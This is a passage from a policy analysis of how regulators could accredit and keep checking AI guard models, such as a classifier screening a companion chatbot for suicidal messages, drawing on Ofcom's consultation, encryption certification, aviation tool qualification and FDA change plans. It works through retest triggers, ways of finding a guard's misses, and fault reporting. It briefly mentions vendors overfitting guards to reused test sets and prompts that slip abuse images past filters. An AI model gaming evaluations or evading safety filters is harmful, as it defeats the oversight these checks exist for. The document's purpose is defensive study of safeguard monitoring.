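The National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates serious and organised crime in the UK, recommended a stated ratio of illegal to harmless content in the test data. It also suggested that testing every product on the same datasets, including real abuse images, could build trust. Videntifier, a technology company, suggested using named industry databases or a standard test database for hash matching. Ofcom replied that developers should be free to choose their own data, provided they can show it is suitable.

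The NCA makes a stronger case for shared datasets than for a fixed ratio, which would not affect recall or the false positive rate. When two developers use different datasets, Ofcom can't tell whether the one with better figures has a better product or had an easier test.

One respondent warned that a classifier for sexual extortion might label messages that solicit abuse images as benign. Ofcom partly addresses this problem in its draft application form, where it asks which offences the product can detect. A similar question would help with guard models, whose self-harm categories often differ from what the legal duty covers.

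Several respondents argued that accuracy depends on where a company uses the software. The social network X wanted continuous evaluation on its own service rather than on hypothetical ones. The NCA suggested assessing a company's whole moderation process, because a combination of tools can change the result. Ofcom replied that it accredits individual products and doesn't know at that stage which service might have to use them. It will consider the particular service before issuing a notice.

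Some respondents said that companies' in-house tools work better than anything they could buy. Ofcom replied that a notice will probably be unnecessary if a service's existing technology is effective enough.

Google asked for flexibility over metrics and said that figures for UK users alone could be difficult to produce. Ofcom agreed to accept results from other countries and figures that companies already report under the EU's Digital Services Act. Cyacomb feared that the audit would favour products already in large-scale use, so Ofcom now lets developers rely more on test results if they have not yet deployed a product widely.

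Rights groups were more concerned about the scanning itself. Big Brother Watch, the Open Rights Group and the Internet Society called for a human rights assessment as part of accreditation. Chayn, another respondent, argued that the scheme did too little to prevent new cybersecurity risks. X objected to accrediting software for services with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. It argued that scanning for specific content is impossible without compromising that encryption.

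Ofcom replied that the Act does not exclude any type of technology, and that it will assess the effects on users' rights when it considers a notice for a particular service. It also tightened the scoring after the consultation. Products must now reach the minimum score on every objective, and the performance metrics objective has a higher threshold than the others.

This is a reasonable reply to objections that depend on the service, such as how many innocent users the software would affect. It is less convincing on encryption. A product that must weaken the security of encrypted messages to work on them will have that flaw on every encrypted service, and Ofcom could identify it during accreditation.

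In May 2026, Ofcom had still not decided whether to assess the products itself or appoint someone else. Google wanted any outside assessor to prove that it could keep companies' methods confidential and had no links to developers of detection software. The NCA wanted safeguards against conflicts of interest, and consistent decisions if Ofcom appointed more than one assessor. Ofcom agreed that these points were relevant.

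### What would carry over to chatbots

A Technology Notice would probably not apply to the companion chatbot in the running example. The Act defines a user-to-user service as one where users may encounter other users' content, but the chatbot talks to each person separately. The notice power is also limited to terrorism and CSEA content, so Ofcom could not use it to require a guard against suicide and self-harm content.

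Ofcom's questions would still be useful to a regulator or deployer assessing such a guard. They cover how the product performs on unfamiliar content and in different languages, how the developer chose the threshold, and what happens when its result is uncertain. For the companion chatbot, a good answer might include recall on indirect messages and teenage slang, and a plan for handling messages that score just below the threshold.

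New guards would have difficulty with the question about long-term performance, because studies shorter than six months earn only 1 point under Ofcom's illustrative grading. Mistral released Shieldstral in August 2026, so by December no study of the released product could have lasted six months. Shieldstral would have needed full marks on the other four performance questions to pass. This grading may be too strict for a technology that changes so quickly, but it would encourage developers to keep measuring a guard after its release.

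Ofcom's position on open-source software would also apply to guard models. To be eligible, a product needs a clearly identified owner, or someone else responsible for developing and maintaining it. A guard that an anonymous developer has modified and uploaded might perform well, but a regulator would have nobody to ask for evidence or fixes.

Accrediting the product alone would work less well for guards that read a policy at run time, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. Unless the accreditation covered a particular policy and threshold, a deployer could use an accredited guard with a vague policy and miss most of the messages the guard was supposed to find.

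A regulator that copied only the audit would also lose the later stages of the UK process. Ofcom can leave questions about the setting where a tool will be used until it considers a notice. By then it will have a skilled person's report on the service, and it can order tests. California's SB 243 has no similar stage, because companies choose their own guards and start using them. A chatbot regulator would therefore have to examine the setting when it approved the guard, or require the deployer to do so before launch.

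Ofcom's main reasons for leaving out testing are weaker when a guard screens for suicidal messages. Clinicians can write realistic examples without breaking the law, and deployers can use real messages if they protect users' privacy. An assessor would not need the secure facilities that make testing with child abuse images so expensive. It could audit the vendor's evidence first, then run the guard on messages kept secret from the vendor and check its recall against a stated minimum.

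The legal problem remains for guards that stop image generators from producing child abuse material, which the EU's AI Act has covered since 2 December 2026. Most assessors could not lawfully hold the images they would need to test an image classifier directly. An authorised body could run the guard on its own secure machines and give the regulator only the error rates. Several countries could share one facility, which would spread the cost and let regulators compare products on the same images.

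## Keeping the approval valid after updates and in service

An assessor can approve only the version of a guard model it examined. Afterwards, the vendor retrains the guard, the deployer adjusts the settings and users invent new slang. A regulator therefore has to decide which changes end an approval and how to detect when an approved guard gets worse.

### What a certificate attaches to

The United States and Canada have strict rules for encryption. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive but unclassified information must use cryptographic modules (the parts of a product that encrypt data and handle keys) certified by the two countries' joint validation programme. The current standard is FIPS 140-3. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test the module and report to the programme. Officials from NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the report and issue the certificate,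 which normally lasts five years.

Each certificate lists a version of the module and the environments in which the laboratory tested it, such as a particular operating system on a particular processor. The vendor may claim that the same version also works in other environments, but the programme does not vouch for that claim. A guard's certificate could similarly list the weights, policy text, threshold, software and languages. A deployer could still use the guard in an untested language, but the certificate would not cover that use.

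The drawback is delay. By 2024, the programme commonly reviewed modules more than a year after the laboratory had finished its work. It began issuing two-year interim certificates to reduce the backlog.

Delay matters most when somebody finds a security hole in a certified module. The vendor may fix it within days, but the certificate doesn't cover the fixed module because it is a new version. An agency must then choose between a certified module with a known hole and a safer one with no certificate. The programme has a faster route for fixes to publicly listed vulnerabilities. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies, has also allowed providers to run patched versions before those versions are validated.

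Guard models would have the same problem whenever a new phrase for suicide spread among teenagers. The vendor could add the phrase to its training data within a week, but the deployer could wait a year for permission to use the retrained model. An emergency route is riskier for guards than for encryption, though. A security patch usually changes a few lines of code that engineers can inspect, whereas retraining can change any verdict, so a guard that has learned one phrase may start to miss another.

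The deployer can avoid this risk by leaving the certified guard unchanged and adding a small filter for the new phrase. If the service flags every message that either the guard or the filter flags, the filter can add false alarms but can't cause new misses. A regulator could allow such additions immediately and require a test only for the retrained guard that eventually replaces both.

### Reusing or changing a qualified tool

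Under aviation's DO-330, a company cannot move a qualified tool to another project without further work, but Pothon explains that it can reuse much of the evidence. The amount of work depends on what has changed:

- **Nothing has changed.** The company can reuse the tool if the new project needs the same qualification level or a lower one, and the version, data, operational requirements and environment are the same.
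- **Only the environment has changed**, for example because the company has bought new workstations. The user shows that the environment in which the developer tested the tool still represents the one in use, and reviews its own operational tests. It doesn't need the developer's help.
- **The tool has changed.** An impact analysis identifies what the company must verify again.

The rule for a changed environment would suit a deployer that moves its guard to new servers, since it could rerun its own tests without waiting for the vendor. The rule for a changed tool works less well. Engineers can often trace which functions of a conventional program a change affects and retest only those, but nobody can do this reliably with new weights. The encryption programme similarly requires only partial retesting of a module if the vendor has changed less than about 30% of its security-relevant features.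 That percentage would be meaningless for a neural network, because a tiny adjustment to every weight might change thousands of verdicts or none at all.

### Changes approved in advance

In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a medical device together with a plan for changing it, so the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. For AI devices, the FDA expects the plan to describe the specific changes, explain how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release each update, and assess the benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use, and the manufacturer should not release an update that fails its tests. A change outside the plan will often need a new application.

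This would suit a guard for suicidal messages, because slang predictably changes. The companion chatbot's vendor could ask permission to retrain the guard every month on newly collected phrases. The plan would set the required recall for each group of users and rule out new languages. It would also include a way for the deployer to return to the previous version.

Such a plan could still allow a bad guard to pass if the vendor tested every update on the same messages. Over a year of monthly updates, the vendor would have 12 chances to adapt the guard to the test, even unintentionally. The plan should therefore provide for fresh test messages and require the vendor to report failed attempts.

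### What should trigger a retest

The amount of retesting should depend on what a change can do to the guard's verdicts:

| Change | What it can affect | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Any verdict | The whole test |
| Higher threshold | More misses | Recall in every group |
| Lower threshold | More false alarms | Specificity, and whether reviewers can cope |
| New policy text | Any verdict, if the guard reads the policy | The whole test |
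| New language or group of users | Messages unlike those in the test | Recall and specificity for that group |
| New version of the main model | The replies an output guard reads, and the target miss rate | The whole test for an output guard, a new target for an input guard |
| Silent update by the vendor | Unknown | The whole test, once the vendor has identified the version |

Threshold changes are the easiest to check. If the deployer saved the guard's score for every test message, it can work out the new recall and specificity without running the guard again. Lowering the threshold can't reduce recall, because every message that scored above the old threshold also scores above the new one.

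Replacing the main model can invalidate an input guard's approval. This is easy to overlook because the guard reads only the user's messages, so its verdicts stay the same. But the 1% target miss rate for the companion chatbot was based on the main model handling 90% of suicidal messages properly without help. If its replacement handled only 80%, the target would fall to 0.5%, and an unchanged guard that had just met the old target would fail.

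An updated guard can also have the same recall as the old version but miss different messages. If both versions catch 990 of the same 1,000 test messages, recall is 99% each time, but the new version may miss ten messages that the old one caught. The deployer should compare the verdicts message by message and ask clinicians to read any new misses, in case they all come from one group or use one kind of phrase.

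A vendor that rents out a guard through an online interface can replace the model without changing its name or telling deployers. The contract should require a fixed version and notice of updates, but the deployer can also check for itself by sending the same few hundred messages every day and comparing the scores. If a message that scored 0.91 for months now scores 0.74, something has changed, even though both scores are above the threshold. If the guard's scores naturally vary between runs, the deployer needs to allow a wider margin before treating a difference as a sign of an update. If the vendor won't let customers stay on a fixed version, a certificate for that version is of very little use to them.

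### How long should approval last?

The UK has not settled how long accreditation should last or how updates should affect it. PUBLIC, the consultancy that wrote Ofcom's feasibility study, describes a proposed four-year cycle but questions whether four years is right when tools develop quickly and may perform worse over time. Under one option, accreditation would apply to a particular version of a tool. A significantly updated version would need to be accredited again before Ofcom could require a service to use it, while the original would stay accredited until the four years ended. PUBLIC leaves the definition of "significant" to further work.

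PUBLIC also sees a risk in a fixed cycle, because products that use machine learning change often and could stop meeting the standards between assessments. But frequent full assessments could put off small developers. It suggests reassessing a product after a major update or when concerns arise about its performance, and accepting a simpler declaration for minor updates.

Developers and police want more certainty about how updates affect accreditation. In Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026), Cyacomb asked which changes a developer can make to a product without losing its accreditation. The National Crime Agency was concerned that a service might update its own systems faster than the developer could upgrade the accredited product, leaving the product obsolete. Ofcom replied that it would consider the effect of updates when setting up the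 scheme.

The sample application form in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026) asks for the version that Ofcom previously accredited and a summary of significant changes since then. Developers would have to judge for themselves which changes were significant. For guard models, a regulator could define an update as significant if it changed more than a stated share of verdicts on a fixed set of messages, or if the updated guard missed any message on a short list that every approved guard must catch. The regulator would need to keep some of the fixed set secret so that vendors could not train on it.

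Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation* also gives four years as the interval between updates to the performance thresholds that Ofcom was then considering. Notices can last 36 months, so if Ofcom issued one for the full term more than a year after accrediting the product, the accreditation would expire before the notice did.

Four years is too long for guard models. A four-year approval granted at the start of December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT's public release, would only now be expiring. One year would be more sensible, with checks in between. For example, Wired-Gov reports that Ofcom introduced spot checks every three months for price comparison websites in its voluntary accreditation scheme, and required them to update their prices at least every two weeks instead of every eight.

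### Finding 50 misses among 989,060 messages

A spot check can show whether the deployer is using the approved version. Showing that this version still works is much harder. In the draft standards in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026), Ofcom expects developers to monitor and report any decline in performance, but ordinary records contain almost no evidence of a guard's misses.

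The companion chatbot's guard passes 989,060 messages a day, of which 50 are misses. That is one in about 19,800. If reviewers read passed messages at random, the number they must read to find ten misses is, on average:

10 × 989,060 / 50 ≈ 198,000

At 15 seconds a message, this takes about 820 hours. Over three months, that is 2,200 messages a day, including weekends, which is enough work for about 1.6 full-time readers. A company with a million messages a day could afford that, but it would also need a lawful basis for reading private conversations and should remove names first.

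The result would be imprecise. Finding ten misses is consistent with about 24 to 92 misses a day, or a miss rate of 2.5% to 9%. The result would also come too late to catch a bad update. If an update doubled the misses to 100 a day, reviewers who read 2,200 messages a day would find about one miss every four or five days instead of one every nine. It could take weeks to tell that difference from chance.

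A guard that misses fewer messages is even harder to check. If it met the 1% target, it would miss only ten suicidal messages a day, and reviewers would have to read every message it passed that day to find them.

### Cheaper ways to look

Reviewers can find misses faster by reading messages that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 of the passed messages fall in this range and include 30 of the 50 misses. Reviewers would need to read about 6,700 of these messages to find ten misses. But they would never see messages the guard scored very low, which may include some with unfamiliar slang.

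Reading a small sample of the low-scoring messages does little to fill this gap. If reviewers read 2,000 of the remaining 969,060 messages and found no misses, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the 969,060 contained fewer than about 1,450 misses. The true number in this example is 20. A deployer that reported only the misses near the threshold would therefore have no good evidence about the rest.

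A second guard can also search the passed messages. It can be larger and slower than the first because no user is waiting for its result. Suppose it catches half of the first guard's misses and wrongly flags 1% of safe messages. It would flag about 9,900 of the passed messages, 25 of them correctly, so reviewers would need to read about 4,000 flagged messages to find ten misses. The other 25 misses would go undetected because both guards passed them.

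It is tempting to use the two guards to estimate how many misses neither of them found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. The same formula would multiply the number of suicidal messages each guard caught and divide by the number both caught. If each guard catches 950 and both catch 925, the estimate is:

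950 × 950 / 925 ≈ 976

The actual number is 1,000. The formula assumes that the guards make independent errors, so it would put the first guard's misses at 26 instead of 50. A regulator should treat such an estimate as a minimum.

A deployer can avoid the need to search by planting messages. It writes messages that express suicidal intent, sends them through the live service from test accounts, and counts how many the guard flags. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into scans of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Planted messages also test everything that should happen after the flag, such as whether the helpline number appears. A deployer could use them to discover a disastrous update the same day.

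Planted messages can only test for what the testers think of, so they won't include slang that the testers have never heard. The vendor may also recognise messages that the deployer uses repeatedly. The deployer should replace some of the planted messages every month, ideally with reworded versions of misses it has found by other means. It must leave flags raised by planted messages out of the referral counts it reports under California's SB 243.

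Reports from users, parents, teachers or crisis lines may reveal phrases that the guard missed and nobody thought to test. But people report few misses, so the regulator can infer almost nothing from an absence of reports.

| Method | Messages read to find ten misses | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Random review | About 198,000 | No particular kind of miss, but changes show up slowly |
| Review near the threshold | About 6,700, if 30 misses are there | Messages with very low scores |
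| Second guard | About 4,000, if it catches half the misses | Mistakes that both guards make |
| Planted messages | None | Phrases the testers did not think of |
| User reports | Only the reports | Most misses |

For the companion chatbot, the deployer should run planted messages every day because they are the quickest way to notice a bad update. The second guard and the review near the threshold should supply new phrases. Random review finds few misses for the effort it takes, but the deployer should continue it because only it could eventually reveal a large group of messages that all the other methods miss.

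### Reporting misses and suspending approval

Other industries have deadlines for reporting faults in approved products. In the United States, aircraft manufacturers must report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they occurred. Makers of medical devices generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA, but five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

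These deadlines are based on the assumption that failures are unusual. A guard with a 1% miss rate is expected to miss ten suicidal messages sent to the chatbot every day, and a regulator that received a report on each would soon stop reading them. The regulator needs reports of misses that may have contributed to serious harm, and of patterns among the misses.

A deployer can look for a pattern by rewording a missed message 20 times and running all 20 versions through the guard. If a guard's misses were scattered at random at a rate of 1%, three or more misses in 20 would happen only about once in 1,000 such tests. Three misses would therefore be a reasonable trigger for a report. The full procedure could be:

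1. The deployer saves the missed message, the guard's score, its version and its settings, then runs the reworded versions.
2. It tells the regulator and the vendor within 24 hours if the miss may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and within five working days if it has found a pattern.
3. It adds temporary protection, such as a filter for the missed phrase or a lower threshold.
4. The regulator or certifier decides whether to keep the approval with conditions, limit it to certain uses, suspend it or withdraw it.
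5. The vendor warns every deployer that uses the same version, and the regulator publishes a notice.
6. The approval returns to normal after the corrected guard passes a test with fresh messages of the kind it missed.

ISO/IEC 17065 already gives certifiers of ordinary products the four options in step 4. The encryption programme's public list similarly separates some older modules, marked "historical", from those whose certificates have been revoked. Agencies can decide whether the risk of keeping a historical module in an existing system is acceptable, but they can no longer rely on a revoked certificate.

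When a guard's approval is suspended, the deployer should normally keep the guard running, add other protection and stop claiming that the guard meets the deployer's legal duty. If the chatbot stayed open without the guard, it would miss all 1,000 suicidal messages a day instead of 50. If the deployer can't provide enough protection, the regulator may have to restrict the chatbot itself, for example by closing it to users under 18.

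A deployer can stop using the verdicts of a guard that grades safety tests, but it must then reconsider the models it released because of those verdicts. A corrected guard or human reviewers can regrade the models' test answers if the deployer kept them, so a regulator should require deployers to keep these answers for as long as the models remain in use.

The hardest step is warning other deployers, and US nuclear rules offer a useful precedent. If a supplier finds a possible defect in a safety-related part but can't tell whether it is dangerous, it must notify its customers within five working days so that they can investigate. A guard's vendor is often in this position because it doesn't know what policy text or threshold each customer uses. A vendor that gives away its model may not even know who its customers are, so the regulator also needs a public list of reported faults for each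 version.

Such a list would help deployers do what DO-330 already requires. Pothon notes that tool users at every qualification level must consider whether known problems affect their own requirements, which may be difficult without information from the vendor. But the list shouldn't always include the content the guard model missed. Publishing a new slang term for suicide would probably do more good than harm, but publishing a prompt that gets abuse images past a filter would help offenders. For a prompt like that, the vendor and regulator should send the details privately to registered deployers and publish only the affected version and the kind of fault.

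Deployers will hesitate to report misses that a plaintiff could later use against them. Confidential reporting has reduced a similar fear among pilots. NASA collects their safety reports on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A regulator could similarly waive its own penalties for a deployer that promptly reported a pattern of misses and corrected it, while leaving injured users free to sue.
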